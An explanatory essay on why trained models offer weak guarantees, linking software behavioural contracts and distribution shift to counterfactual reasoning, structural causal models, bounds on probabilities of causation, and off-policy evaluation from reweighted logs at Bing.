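# Counterfactual reasoning and behavioural contracts for predictable machine-learning systems

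## Why trained models come with weak guarantees

In machine learning, a developer builds software by supplying examples instead of rules. To make a program that recognises objects in photographs, the developer collects pictures, labels them, and runs a training algorithm that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The result is called a trained model. The developer then runs the model on labelled pictures that the training algorithm never saw, called the test set, and counts the errors. That count is often the only guarantee a user gets, and it covers only data of the same kind as the test set.

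Counterfactual reasoning and behavioural contracts are two approaches to getting firmer guarantees. Counterfactual reasoning, which statisticians have worked on since the 1920s, means working out what would have happened if the world had been different in a stated way. A behavioural contract, an idea from software engineering, is a guarantee about what a component does under stated conditions. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) presents the two together as ways of thinking about models that are given unfamiliar data. The paper drew on a complaint that engineers at large internet companies had been making for a couple of years.

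### A sorting routine and an object recogniser

The best-known version of the complaint comes from Léon Bottou, then a researcher at Facebook, in an invited talk to a machine-learning conference. Bottou (2015), in *Two big challenges in machine learning*, began by asking how people build very large things. By his rough counts, a car has 30,000 parts, an aeroplane 3 million, and the Debian operating system 400 million lines of code, far more than anyone can keep in mind. Engineers cope by relying on specifications, precise statements of what a part must do, and ignoring the details. For example, they pick a standard screw by its size and strength and leave the alloy to the manufacturer. Sometimes the abstraction leaks and somebody has to look inside the part, and Bottou held that these leaks limit the complexity of what people can build. Software leaks less than machinery because a program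 is close to a piece of mathematics, and people can use a theorem without rechecking its proof.

Trained models come with very weak guarantees. Bottou gives the example of a hypothetical object recogniser that "detects 1000 object categories with less than 1% errors". That error rate refers to one particular test set, and the guarantee no longer applies if the mix of pictures changes. It also does not mean that each new picture has an independent 1% chance of a mistake.

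He then compared two clever programmers. One finds an inventive use for a sorting routine and feeds it data that its author never had in mind. The routine still sorts the data, and the program works. The other finds an equally inventive use for the recogniser, but the new pictures do not resemble the test data, so the recogniser outputs nonsense and the program fails. Bottou added that collecting new data and retraining may or may not help. He said the recogniser came with a "weak contract".

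### What a contract is

The idea goes back to work on proving programs correct. Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) introduced the notation P {Q} R, where Q is a program, P (the precondition) is a statement about the program's variables before it runs, and R is a statement about them afterwards. This means that if P is true when Q starts, R will be true when Q finishes. Hoare contrasted proving such statements with programmers' usual practice of trying a program on a fair variety of cases and, once those work, believing that it always will. A test-set score is the same kind of evidence as those trials, but from far more cases.

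A rule for joining programs makes the notation useful in large systems. If the result proved for one program is the precondition of the next, running the two in sequence delivers the final result, and nobody needs to look inside either. Guarantees written in this notation have to be read carefully. Hoare's worked example divides x by y through repeated subtraction, and he proved, with no precondition, that it ends with a correct quotient and remainder. If y is zero, the program subtracts zero for ever, but the theorem is still true because it applies only to runs that finish.

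Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, turned this logic into a working method for programmers and built it into his programming language, Eiffel. His model was a courier firm in Paris. The client hands over a package of at most 5 kilograms, no side longer than 2 metres, and pays 100 francs; the firm delivers it within four hours. If the package is too heavy, the firm owes nothing. In Eiffel the programmer writes the precondition after the word "require" and the result, or postcondition, after "ensure". A contract for sorting, in that style, takes three lines:

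```
sort (list)
require   any two items in the list can be compared
ensure    the output has the same items, in ascending order
```

A contract pairs an assumption, which the component's surroundings must satisfy, with a guarantee, which the component must satisfy whenever the assumption holds. Preconditions and postconditions are the assumptions and guarantees of single routines. Meyer's rule for blame follows from this, that a broken precondition is a bug in the calling code and a broken postcondition is a bug in the routine.

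In the same form, the contract for Bottou's recogniser would look like this:

```
recognise (picture)
require   pictures come from the same source, in the same mix, as the test set
ensure    on average, fewer than 1 answer in 100 is wrong
```

This contract has several defects that the sorting contract does not. The seller never wrote down the "require" line, which violates Meyer's No Hidden Clauses principle that a client who meets every condition in the contract is entitled to the result. Writing the line down would not help much, because the buyer cannot check it. A buyer can tell whether items are comparable by looking at the list in hand, but the right mix of pictures is a property of a whole stream, so no single picture can violate it. Under Meyer's rule, the buyer is then at fault for the nonsense, having broken a condition that they had no practical way to test.

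The "ensure" line is weak too, because it limits only the average error rate. If the 1,000 categories are equally common, a recogniser could mislabel every picture in nine of them and still have an error rate below 1%.

### Distribution shift

Statisticians describe "the same source, in the same mix" with a probability distribution, which gives the chance of each combination of input x and correct answer y. Amodei and colleagues write p0 for the distribution of the training data and p\* for the distribution of the data the model receives in use. Distribution shift is a difference between p0 and p\*. The inputs can change, as when a camera moves from daylight to night, or the relation between inputs and correct answers can change, as when a word takes on a new meaning.

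The error rate of a model f under a distribution p is the probability, for a pair (x, y) drawn from p, that f(x) differs from y. A test set drawn from p0 estimates the error rate under p0, but the user cares about the error rate under p\*. The two rates are equal if the distributions are, but if the distributions differ and nothing more is known about how, the test score puts no limit on the error rate in use. For example, the recogniser will fail every time for a buyer who photographs only the nine bad categories, even though the seller's figure is accurate.

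Bottou thought that enormous datasets make the problem worse. People used to assemble datasets by hand, and took some care to match the data to the conditions of use. Very large datasets exist only because machines collect them, and then nobody checks that the data match those conditions. He concluded that all large-scale datasets are biased.

A model under shift also tends to give no sign that it is failing. Amodei and colleagues reported from their own experience that speech recognisers trained on clean recordings do very poorly on noisy ones, yet remain highly confident in their wrong transcriptions. Their running example was an imaginary cleaning robot that has never seen a pet, meets one in an office, and tries to wash it with soap. A safety check that is itself a trained model, such as one that judges whether a route is clear, can also fail without warning. Amodei and colleagues therefore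 wanted a system that often does well on p\* and can detect when it is doing badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. This is difficult because developers have plenty of labelled data from p0 but little or none from p\*.

### Learned parts inside larger systems

The example so far has involved one model and one user, but Bottou was worried about systems with many parts. Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google (2015) described the problems of such systems in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. They borrowed the metaphor of technical debt, the long-term cost of building something quickly, and traced much of that cost to eroded boundaries between components. Engineers maintain a boundary by specifying what the component behind it must do, but they use machine learning exactly when nobody can write the desired behaviour as program logic without relying on outside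 data.

A model's inputs are entangled. If the distribution of one input changes, the weight that training gives to all the others may change too. Adding an input, removing one, or adjusting a training setting may have the same effect. Sculley and colleagues called this the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

The problem is worse between models, because improving one can harm another. Suppose one team's model uses a score that another team's system produces, and the score has always run a little high. Training has adapted the model to that error, so the model gets worse when the other team corrects the score without announcing it. Hoare argued that one can always replace a subroutine with another that satisfies the same criterion. Here nobody had stated a criterion, so the model came to depend on the score as it was, including its errors. The team making the change often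 does not know whom it will harm, since other groups may be reading a model's output from a log file without having told anyone.

In one of their cases, a company moves to a new numbering scheme for its products and leaves both old and new numbers in the model as inputs. A year later someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, although the model still relies on them for some products. Other cases involve cause and effect. Two inputs may rise and fall together although only one of them influences the outcome, and many training methods give equal weight to both or pick the wrong one. The model then fails when conditions change and the two inputs no longer move together.

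Learned components can also affect each other through the behaviour of users, even when their code is not connected. Bottou told a story of two teams working on one web page. The red team chooses which recommendations to show, and includes a few at random to find good ones it has overlooked. The blue team chooses fonts, and its model learns to shrink whatever users seem not to like, which soon includes the random recommendations. Users ignore them because they are small, so the red team's experiments never turn up anything better, and the team decides that its model was right the first time and that it can explore less. Both teams followed good practice, but the red team assumed that the page would display random recommendations like any others, and no contract between the teams mentioned this.

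All this evidence is testimony from experienced people. Sculley and colleagues gave no failure rates, and Bottou's teams are an illustration, so we can't tell from either source how often such things happen, but the two agree closely on the mechanism. Sculley and colleagues suggested many remedies, most of them matters of engineering discipline. These include keeping a frozen copy of another system's score until the new version has been vetted, restricting who may read a model's output, and regularly testing which inputs the model could do without. They also suggested monitoring the live system, for instance by checking that it predicts each outcome about as often as that outcome occurs, though they acknowledged that a model that ignores its inputs and always predicts the average would pass this check.

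### The call for weaker contracts

Bottou closed with a few ideas for stronger contracts. One was to maximise coverage instead of average accuracy. Coverage is the range of inputs on which the system is reliable, and the system would decline to answer outside it. With search queries, a few are very common and a great many are rare, so each doubling of the data adds less to average accuracy than the last, while the number of distinct queries that a system can learn to answer correctly keeps growing without slowing.

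Amodei and colleagues discussed the same problem a year later, citing Bottou's talk and an earlier workshop version of the Google paper. They considered the most important failure to be an "extremely brittle implicit contract", under which most machine-learning systems need to perform well only if the training and test distributions are identical. That condition is rare in practice and hard to check. They wanted systems that perform well "under weaker contracts that are easier to reason about".

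The wording is confusing because Bottou used "weak" to criticise contracts that give the buyer little, while Amodei and colleagues used "weaker" favourably, for contracts that require less of the buyer. A weaker assumption is true in more situations. Meyer had already explained why that is an improvement. A routine that replaces another may require less of its callers or deliver more to them, but never the reverse, so anyone who could rely on the old contract can rely on the new one.

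Their main example was the partially specified model, a standard tool in econometrics, in which the modeller makes assumptions about some aspects of the distribution and leaves the rest open. Let the quantity to predict be a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise, y = ⟨w\*, x⟩ + v, and assume only that the noise averages zero at every x, that is, E[v | x] = 0. Now try any other weights w. At a given x, the expected squared error of the prediction ⟨w, x⟩ is

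⟨w\* − w, x⟩² + E[v² | x].

The noise term E[v² | x] does not depend on w, and ⟨w\* − w, x⟩² is zero when w = w\*. So w\* is the best choice at every x, and therefore under every distribution of x. The modeller can estimate w\* from p0, if the inputs there vary enough, and keep using it after the inputs shift. This replaces the assumption that p\* equals p0 with the assumption that the noise still averages to zero at every x.

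That is a real gain, but it has two limits. The guarantee is only that no other weighted sum does better, so the error can still be large, and if the world gets noisier, every prediction gets worse. The new assumption also still involves y, which nobody observes when the model is used without labels. Amodei and colleagues themselves raised this objection against a related assumption, covariate shift, under which the inputs change but the relation between input and answer stays fixed. They called that assumption very strong and untestable, and warned that it could lead to silent failures. They also wondered whether partially specified models would ever get beyond simple situations and cautious predictions.

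Two other methods for improving contracts came from outside statistics. In reachability analysis, a system may pursue performance only while a known, conservative policy (a rule for choosing actions) could still return it to a safe region. In model repair, engineers alter a trained model so that it has specified safety properties.

All of this was a research agenda. Five years later, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), which shares two authors with the 2016 paper, still listed robustness first among its four research problems.

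### Where counterfactuals come in

The other viewpoint Amodei and colleagues recommended was counterfactual reasoning. They wrote that distribution shift is "in some sense" a particular type of counterfactual, because predicting how a model will do under p\* means working out what it would have done if the world had produced different data. The qualification is sensible, since a strict counterfactual query is about what would have happened in one observed case if something had been different, whereas a shift concerns a whole population of cases. They found the early applications to machine learning exciting but thought much work remained before the methods could handle high-dimensional, complex problems.

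They presented the two viewpoints without connecting them, but the connection is not hard to make. A guarantee has to hold in every possible world where its assumption is true. For an ordinary trained model, there is only one such world as far as the data are concerned, the one described by p0, and the developer can study it by testing. Weakening the assumption adds more worlds, most of which nobody has data from. To find out whether the guarantee holds in those, the developer has to use counterfactual reasoning to work out what the system would do there.

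Suppose the maker of the cleaning robot wants to promise that the robot never puts soap on a living thing, in any office. Some offices have pets, so the assumption covers situations the robot has never been in, and a log of its past work in empty offices cannot directly show whether it would keep the promise. The maker has to ask what the robot would have done on one of those recorded afternoons if a cat had been asleep on the floor. If it would have washed the cat, the maker can change the robot or narrow the assumption to offices without animals, which makes the customer responsible for keeping animals out.

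## Answering a counterfactual query, and when data cannot answer it

To answer a counterfactual query such as the one about the robot and the cat, the maker needs both the log and an account of how causes produce effects in the robot and its surroundings. The standard form of this account is the structural causal model, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed from equations that econometricians used in the 1940s and 1950s.

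### Structural causal models

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines a structural causal model as a set of variables the model explains, a set of background factors it does not explain, an equation for each explained variable, and a probability distribution over the background factors. Each equation computes its variable from that variable's direct causes and some of the background factors. The values of the background factors therefore determine every explained variable, and all randomness in the model comes from the background factors.

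An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value. In the model, this means replacing the variable's equation with that value and leaving the other equations unchanged. The notation do(X = 1) stands for the intervention that sets X to 1.

Their running example is an invented drug. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to a disease. The drug saves every resistant patient and kills everybody else. Without it, 70% of resistant patients survive, and 30% of the others. Doctors usually prescribe it to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom that only resistant patients have. Anyone who knows the equations can answer three kinds of question about this population:

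| Kind of question | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Of the patients who took the drug, how many survived? | 74%, against 32% of those who did not take it |
| Intervention | How many would survive if everybody had to take it? | 25%, against 40% if nobody could |
| Counterfactual | Of the patients who went without it and died, how many would have lived had they taken it? | 2% |

The drug looks good in the records because doctors mostly give it to people it helps. Giving it to everyone would cause many deaths, since the model implies that about 89% of the untreated patients who survived would have died on the drug. The counterfactual answer supports the doctors' decisions, because only 2% of the untreated patients who died would have survived on it. No trial could measure that 2% directly, because those patients are dead and can't be given the drug.

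### Pearl's three steps

Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, answers a counterfactual query in three steps, which he calls abduction, action and prediction. Suppose the cleaning robot has to stop within 3 metres of noticing a person. On a dry floor, at V metres per second, it stops in V²/2 metres. One afternoon it was moving at 2 metres per second, needed 5 metres to stop, and hit somebody. The counterfactual query is whether it would have stopped in time at 1 metre per second.

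Assume that only spilled oil ever lengthens the robot's stops. The robot cannot brake on oil, so it slides across the patch at full speed and then brakes as usual. If the patch is U metres long, the stopping distance is D = U + V²/2.

1. Abduction: infer the background factor from what happened. 5 = U + 2, so the patch was 3 metres long.
2. Action: delete the equation by which the robot chose its speed, and write V = 1.
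3. Prediction: recompute with the same patch of oil. D = 3 + 1/2 = 3.5 metres.

The robot would have hit the person anyway. Abduction makes the answer specific to this afternoon. The answer to a plain question about an intervention, such as how far the robot travels if somebody caps its speed at 1 metre per second, is an average over all floors, most of which are dry. If the evidence leaves several values of U possible, abduction gives each a probability, and the final answer is also a probability.

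The prediction step must not assume that the collision happened. Pearl illustrates this with two sentences about the Kennedy assassination. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", because they take Kennedy's death as given and infer another killer. Few accept "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have", which requires them to reconsider events from before the shooting without assuming that Kennedy dies.

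The answer also depends heavily on the equation. Suppose the cause was a film of water, which weakens the brakes over the whole floor, so that D = U × V²/2. Abduction now gives U = 2.5, and at 1 metre per second the robot would have stopped in 1.25 metres, with plenty of room. The log entry, 2 metres per second and 5 metres, is the same in both cases. If the floor is still in the same state, the maker can inspect it or drive the robot over it again more slowly, but often there is nothing left to inspect. In Pearl's medical example, nobody can test the same patient both with and without the treatment.

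### Two models that no experiment can tell apart

Experiments on other cases may not make up for this, however many are run, as a small example shows. Let X be a choice between two controllers for the robot, numbered 0 and 1, and let Y = 1 mean that the run ends in failure. U is a fair coin that nobody sees, and a separate coin picks X. In one model Y = U, so the controller makes no difference. In the other Y = X XOR U, so the run fails when exactly one of X and U is 1.

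| Hidden coin | Y = U, controller 0 | Y = U, controller 1 | Y = X XOR U, controller 0 | Y = X XOR U, controller 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U = 0 | works | works | works | fails |
| U = 1 | fails | fails | fails | works |

In both models, each controller fails in half of its runs, and each combination of X and Y appears in a quarter of passive records. Suppose a run with controller 0 worked. Abduction gives U = 0 in both models. With controller 1, the same run would still have worked if Y = U, but would have failed if Y = X XOR U. The probability of failure is therefore 0 in one model and 1 in the other, and even a million more trials would not help an investigator determine which is correct.

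This pair simplifies an example that Bareinboim and colleagues adapted from Pearl, in which a patient took a treatment and died. In one of their models the patient would have died anyway, and in the other the patient would have lived without the treatment. When Y = X XOR U, switching controllers ruins half of the runs and rescues the other half, so the two effects cancel in every average. The owner of a ruined run, or a court, therefore cannot use those averages to decide whether the choice of controller caused the damage.

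### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that this kind of gap is typical. Their causal hierarchy theorem covers structural causal models with finitely many explained variables, each with finitely many possible values, and no causal loops. Counterfactuals "collapse" to interventions in a model if every other model that agrees with it on all interventions also agrees with it on all counterfactuals, so that a complete set of experiments would settle them. Interventions can collapse to associations in the same sense. The theorem is that the models in which any collapse occurs form a set of measure zero, which means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of being one of them.

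The theorem assumes perfect knowledge of every association and the result of every experiment, so more data or computing power would not help. It assumes nothing about the mechanisms except that they contain no loops. The people who proved it warn against reading it as a general impossibility result, because most work in the field is about which modest assumptions make which inferences valid.

Exceptions exist even though they have measure zero. If X is a coin flip and Y copies X, like a lamp wired to a switch, then experiments settle every counterfactual. Engineers build deterministic parts on purpose rather than drawing machines at random from the space of all models, so exceptions are more common in engineered systems than "almost never" suggests.

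Under the theorem, data can still answer some counterfactual queries about individuals. In the drug example, one such query is what fraction of the patients who received the drug would have survived without it. In a trial that withholds the drug from everyone, 40% of the population survive. In the ordinary records, 22.7% of the population went without the drug and survived. The difference, 17.3% of the population, must be people who took the drug but would have survived without it. Since 29% of the population took the drug, the answer is 17.3/29, or about 60%, compared with the 74% of them who actually survived. This query specifies which treatment the patients received but leaves their outcomes open. The difficulty in the robot example arose because that query also specified the outcome.

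A query like this is identifiable, meaning that the available kind of data and the stated causal assumptions together determine its answer uniquely. Shpitser and Pearl (2008), in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, worked out exactly when a query can be computed given a causal diagram, which shows what directly affects what. A related question is whether any physical procedure could sample from the counterfactual distribution itself. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) calls this realizability and builds on a test for it that Raghavan and Bareinboim published in 2025.

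Investigators get past the hierarchy theorem by making assumptions. In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021), two of the people behind the theorem, proved that no assumption strong enough to license arbitrary counterfactual inferences from observations and experiments can itself be verified statistically. This holds even for someone who can run every conceivable experiment and knows the order in which the variables take their values. It also holds under a lenient standard of verification, which requires only a series of tests that settles on the assumption when it is true and rarely accepts it when it is false.

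The proof uses small changes that no experiment can detect. For example, a treatment may affect nobody because half of the people recover with or without it and the other half recover in neither case. Replacing a tiny share of the first group with people who recover only if treated, and an equal share of the second with people who recover only if untreated, leaves the results of every experiment unchanged but makes some outcomes depend on the treatment. A contract that relies on such an assumption therefore has a "require" line that testing cannot confirm, so support for it has to come from knowledge of the underlying mechanism.

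### Bounds, and what narrows them

Data can sometimes limit a counterfactual probability to a range even when they cannot determine its exact value. *Counterfactual Probabilities* (Balke and Pearl, 2013; first published in 1994) shows how to find that range, starting with an example about a party. When Ann goes, Bob goes 90% of the time, and when she stays away, he stays away 90% of the time. Tonight both are absent. How likely is it that Bob would be there if Ann were? If unrelated things such as illness cause the exceptions, Balke and Pearl put the answer at 90%. If Bob makes exceptions only when he is angry with Ann, and then does the opposite of what she does, the answer is 100%, because his absence tonight proves that he is not angry.

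Their method replaces all the unknown background factors with Bob's possible types. Whatever is going on in his life, on a given night he either comes regardless, stays away regardless, follows Ann or does the opposite. The data impose two constraints:

- P(follows) + P(comes regardless) = 0.9
- P(opposite) + P(comes regardless) = 0.1

Ann and Bob are both absent tonight, so Bob either follows Ann or stays away regardless. These two types have a total probability of 0.9, so the answer is P(follows)/0.9. By the second constraint, P(comes regardless) lies between 0 and 0.1, so P(follows) lies between 0.8 and 0.9, which gives a useful range of 89% to 100% for the answer. For the two controllers, the same calculation gives a range of 0% to 100%, so the data do not narrow the answer at all. Larger problems have more types, and a computer has to search for the extremes. Balke and Pearl caution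 that a search that stops at a local optimum may report false bounds.

In *Probabilities of Causation*, Tian and Pearl (2013; first published in 2000) derived formulas for the most common cases and showed that these bounds are the tightest possible without further assumptions. One formula limits how many of the untreated patients who died would have been saved by the drug. If everybody took the drug, 25% of the population would survive. Patients who took it and survived make up 21.5%, so at most 3.5% of the population died untreated but would have survived with the drug. Since 48.3% of the population died untreated, the drug would have saved at most 3.5/48.3, or about 7%, of those patients. The true figure in the model is 2%, but someone with only a trial and the hospital records could rule out the claim that withholding the drug caused most of these deaths.

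Assumptions can narrow a range of possible answers to a single value. Suppose a company sends a software update to a random half of its robots, and 30% of the updated robots fail, compared with 10% of the rest. How likely is it that an updated robot that failed would have worked without the update? Out of every 100 robots, 30 would fail with the update and 10 would fail without it. If all 10 are among the 30, the update caused 20 of the 30 failures. If none of them are, because the update fixed those 10 and broke 30 others, it caused all 30. The probability is therefore between two-thirds and 1. Under the assumption of monotonicity, which means that the update never prevents a failure, all 10 must be among the 30, so the probability is exactly two-thirds.

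Tian and Pearl pointed out that courts have often used a doubling of risk as the criterion for liability. If the failure rate more than doubles, the lower bound is above one half, so "more probable than not" is a safe conclusion even without monotonicity, as long as nothing else differs between the two groups.

Data can disprove monotonicity. If a drug never kills anyone who would have lived without it, survival when everyone takes it must be at least as high as survival when doctors choose who takes it. In the example, survival is 25% when everyone takes the drug and 44% when doctors choose, so the assumption is false. Passing this test proves little, however. The figures for the software update pass it, but they are consistent both with the update rescuing ten robots in a hundred and with it rescuing none.

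Recent papers treat monotonicity with caution. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026), on choosing the studies that narrow a range at the lowest cost, lists monotonicity alongside real trials but assigns it a cost as a commitment, because no trial can measure whether it holds. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) argues that monotonicity is too strong an assumption if the mechanisms are themselves random. The paper's weaker version requires only that the cause never lowers the probability of the effect, whatever the hidden state. Under that version, the two-thirds for the updated robot would again be only the lower end of a range. Knowledge of the mechanism can also help narrow the range. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) obtains tighter ranges than Tian and Pearl's from a partly known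 causal diagram.

### Rerunning the program

Counterfactual queries are much easier to answer for a trained model than for a patient, because the developer can run the same case twice. Bareinboim and colleagues remark that anyone who knows the mechanisms can get every causal answer by simulating them. For a trained model, the mechanisms are the code and the learned numbers, and the background factors are the input and the random seed, the number from which the program generates its "random" choices. If the developer has logged the input and the seed, abduction only requires reading them from the log.

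If the coin U in the controller example came from a logged seed, and Y were the program's output, one rerun with X = 1 would show which model was true. A rerun can also answer part of the cat question. The maker pastes a sleeping cat into the recorded camera images, reruns the software, and checks whether it sends the command to apply soap. The answer is exact if the hardware repeats its arithmetic exactly and the edited images match what the camera would have captured.

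Reusing the seed does not guarantee that a changed run gets the same random draws. *What is a counterfactual*, an introduction on the forum LessWrong, uses a dice game as an example. To say what would have happened after a different move, one has to know whether the player would have got the same roll. In software, a changed run may use one extra random number, which shifts every later draw by one place. Programmers can prevent this by giving each component its own seed. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) puts the factual and counterfactual worlds into one probability space, so the modeller has to state how much randomness the two worlds share. When a language model picks its next word at random and the change alters the odds, what counts as "the same luck" is a convention, and the Gumbel-max model is one such convention.

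Reruns are reliable until the changed system does something that the original did not. If the original robot went straight on and the changed one turns left, the recorded video no longer shows what its camera would have seen. The log also doesn't show whether the cat would have woken up and run away. The maker has no equations for the cat, so this part of the question has the same problem as the patient example. A simulator can supply equations, but then the answer is about the simulated cat. Reruns can check a contract's guarantee about the program's commands on any recorded input, but checking a guarantee about the consequences of those commands also requires assumptions about the world.

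### Learning the world's equations from data

The hierarchy theorem also applies to neural networks trained to supply the missing equations from video or robot sensor data, however well they predict. It still applies when millions of pixels are replaced with a few meaningful variables such as "cat" and "floor", because *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) proves a version of the theorem for models that describe a system at a coarser level. The extra information has to come from an assumption about the form of the equations, and the recent papers differ mainly in which assumption they choose.

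*Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) states that a learned model's background factors must match the real ones one to one for it to give the right counterfactuals. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) explains that, in robotics, two models can agree on every visible movement of a robot arm but disagree about what friction or slight misplacement of an object lay behind a particular run. The models then carry different hidden conditions into the counterfactual, and the visible data cannot reveal the mismatch. The paper's experiments use MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Each recorded run is paired with a balanced set of alternative actions, selected from a pool so that some change whether the task succeeds and others do not. Outside a simulator, researchers seldom have the true counterfactual outcomes to compare with a model's answers.

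One way to get the matching is to assume that the hidden factor always pushes the outcome in the same direction. Suppose a worse floor means a longer stop at every speed. Then a stop that was among the longest 1% at 2 metres per second would also have been among the longest 1% at 1 metre per second, and test runs at the lower speed show how long such stops are. This assumption also rules out Y = X XOR U, where a higher U causes failure under one controller and prevents it under the other. But it is a strong assumption. If some floors have oil on them and others have water, the ranking from good floors to bad ones can change with the speed.

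Another option is to assume that the disturbance simply adds to the effect of the action, as the patch of oil did. The gap between the predicted and the observed outcome then measures the disturbance, and the developer can reuse that gap with a different action. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) does this with networks that learn to predict how a scene will develop. It justifies the method by assuming that actions and disturbances reach the system through separate channels, and derives from this that reusing the gap is approximately right for smooth motion, with a limit on the error. It also names conditions under which the method can fail, including physical contact and faults that multiply the effect of an action. The wet floor is such a fault, so reusing the 3-metre gap there would predict a stopping distance of 3.5 metres at the lower speed, when the true distance is 1.25 metres. The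 exception for contact matters because many of the accidents that people want to investigate are collisions.

All these methods can go wrong if the assumed form of the equations is wrong, which statisticians call mis-specification. Jacob Steinhardt hoped that counterfactual reasoning would remedy this. His *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* (2018) gives the example of a straight line fitted to data that follow a curve. The best line depends on which stretch of the curve the data cover, and more data from the same stretch do not help. Steinhardt proposed judging a model by its predictions across many counterfactual situations, so that any hidden quantity in it would have to be right wherever it had a measurable effect. Ilya Shpitser, whose work on identification appears above, replied in the comments that he did not see how counterfactuals get around mis-specification. In his view,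 counterfactuals are sometimes what one wants to know, and the form of the model is then one more thing to worry about.

The results on identifiability support Shpitser. Steinhardt's standard is good, but a developer can apply it only where somebody has collected data, and for most counterfactual situations nobody has. The standard is easier to meet for averages. A company deciding whether to release a changed system mostly wants to know how often it would fail, which is a question about an intervention. If the old system made some of its choices at random, the company may be able to answer that question from existing logs by giving some recorded cases more weight than others.

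## Estimating from logs how a changed system would have performed

Companies that rank search results or advertisements log what they displayed and what users clicked, and would like to use these logs to judge a change before releasing it. This is difficult because the old system decided what went into the logs. Bottou illustrated the problem in his talk with a common click model, which treats the chance of a click as the product of two numbers, one for the position on the page and one for the appeal of the item. The site estimates both from its logs, puts the most appealing item in the best position, and then retrains on the resulting clicks.

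### A click model that trains on its own output

The model is slightly wrong if position matters more in some searches than in others. Bottou gives an example with two kinds of search, C1 and C2. In C1, the true position effects are 0.8 for the top place and 0.2 for the second. In C2, they are 0.6 and 0.4. A model with a single pair of numbers for all searches will estimate values in between, say 0.7 and 0.3. Each kind of search has two items to display, with true appeals of 0.12 and 0.10. The model scores an item by dividing the item's click rate by the estimated position effect.

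| Search | Item on top | Score of the better item | Score of the worse item | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | better | 0.8 × 0.12 / 0.7 = 0.137 | 0.2 × 0.10 / 0.3 = 0.067 | no change |
| C1 | worse | 0.2 × 0.12 / 0.3 = 0.080 | 0.8 × 0.10 / 0.7 = 0.114 | no change |
| C2 | better | 0.6 × 0.12 / 0.7 = 0.103 | 0.4 × 0.10 / 0.3 = 0.133 | items swap |
| C2 | worse | 0.4 × 0.12 / 0.3 = 0.160 | 0.6 × 0.10 / 0.7 = 0.086 | items swap |

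In C1, whichever item starts on top stays there. If that is the worse item, the site gets 0.104 clicks per page instead of 0.116, about a tenth fewer, and collecting more data from the same layout only reinforces the mistake. In C2, the two items swap places every time the site retrains on its latest logs. The model is only slightly wrong in these cases, yet it gets stuck or never settles.

In the stuck case, a test on the logs would not find the problem, because the model is wrong only about the layout that the site has not displayed. For the top item, the model predicts a click rate of 0.114 × 0.7 = 0.08, which matches the observed rate.

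### Reweighting the logs

An experiment on live users would expose the error. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, explain why the team running advertising on Microsoft's Bing search engine could not answer every question with an experiment. Each experiment needs a finished version of the change, typically takes a couple of months, and uses up traffic. They wanted to answer many questions from one set of logs. They have the system make some of its choices at random, log the probability of each choice, and later weight each logged case according to how likely the changed system would have been to make the same choice.

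To see why this works, let x be the situation (a user and a search), a the system's choice, and r the result, for example 1 for a click and 0 for none. The old policy picks a with probability π_old(a | x), and the new one would pick it with probability π_new(a | x). The probability of a whole record under the old policy is

p(x) × π_old(a | x) × p(r | x, a).

Under the new policy only the middle factor differs. Dividing the new probability by the old one therefore cancels the first and last factors and leaves the importance weight

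w = π_new(a | x) / π_old(a | x).

The expected result under the new policy equals the expected value of w × r under the old one, so an analyst can estimate it by averaging w × r over the logs:

estimate = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ) / n.

The last factor, p(r | x, a), describes how users behave, and it is unknown. Rerunning the software on old inputs can't show what users would have clicked on a page that no user saw. Reweighting the logged data doesn't require knowing this factor, because it is the same under the old and changed systems and cancels in the ratio of their probabilities. Using old data in this way to evaluate a policy that did not produce it is called off-policy evaluation.

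Suppose an old policy shows advertisement a 90% of the time and b 10% of the time, at random. In 1,000 logged cases, users clicked on a in 90 of 900 and on b in 15 of 100. How would a new policy with the proportions reversed have done? Each record of a gets the weight 0.1/0.9, or 1/9, and each record of b gets 0.9/0.1, or 9. The estimate is

(90 × 1/9 + 15 × 9) / 1,000 = 0.145,

compared with 0.105 for the old policy. It is the right answer if the true click rates are 0.10 and 0.15, because 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.145.

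However, most of the estimate comes from 15 clicks. The effective sample size, a common measure of the information left after reweighting, is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 1,000²/8,111, or about 123, so the 1,000 logs give about as much information as 123 cases collected with the new policy. The usual 95% interval around the estimate, 0.077 to 0.213, includes 0.105, so these logs are not enough to establish that the new policy is better.

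The same fix works for the stuck ranking in C1. If the site swaps the two items on a random tenth of its pages and logs each swap, then with enough pages the reweighted logs will show 0.116 clicks for one order and 0.104 for the other.

### The test at Bing

Bottou and colleagues tried the method on reserves, the minimum scores an advertisement needs to appear in the prominent positions above the search results. Higher reserves mean fewer prominent advertisements. For each page, the modified system multiplied the reserves by a random number that averaged 1 and lay between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95% of cases. It logged 22 million pages over five weeks. The researchers used these logs to estimate how many prominent advertisements and clicks, and how much revenue, an average page would have produced with higher or lower reserves.

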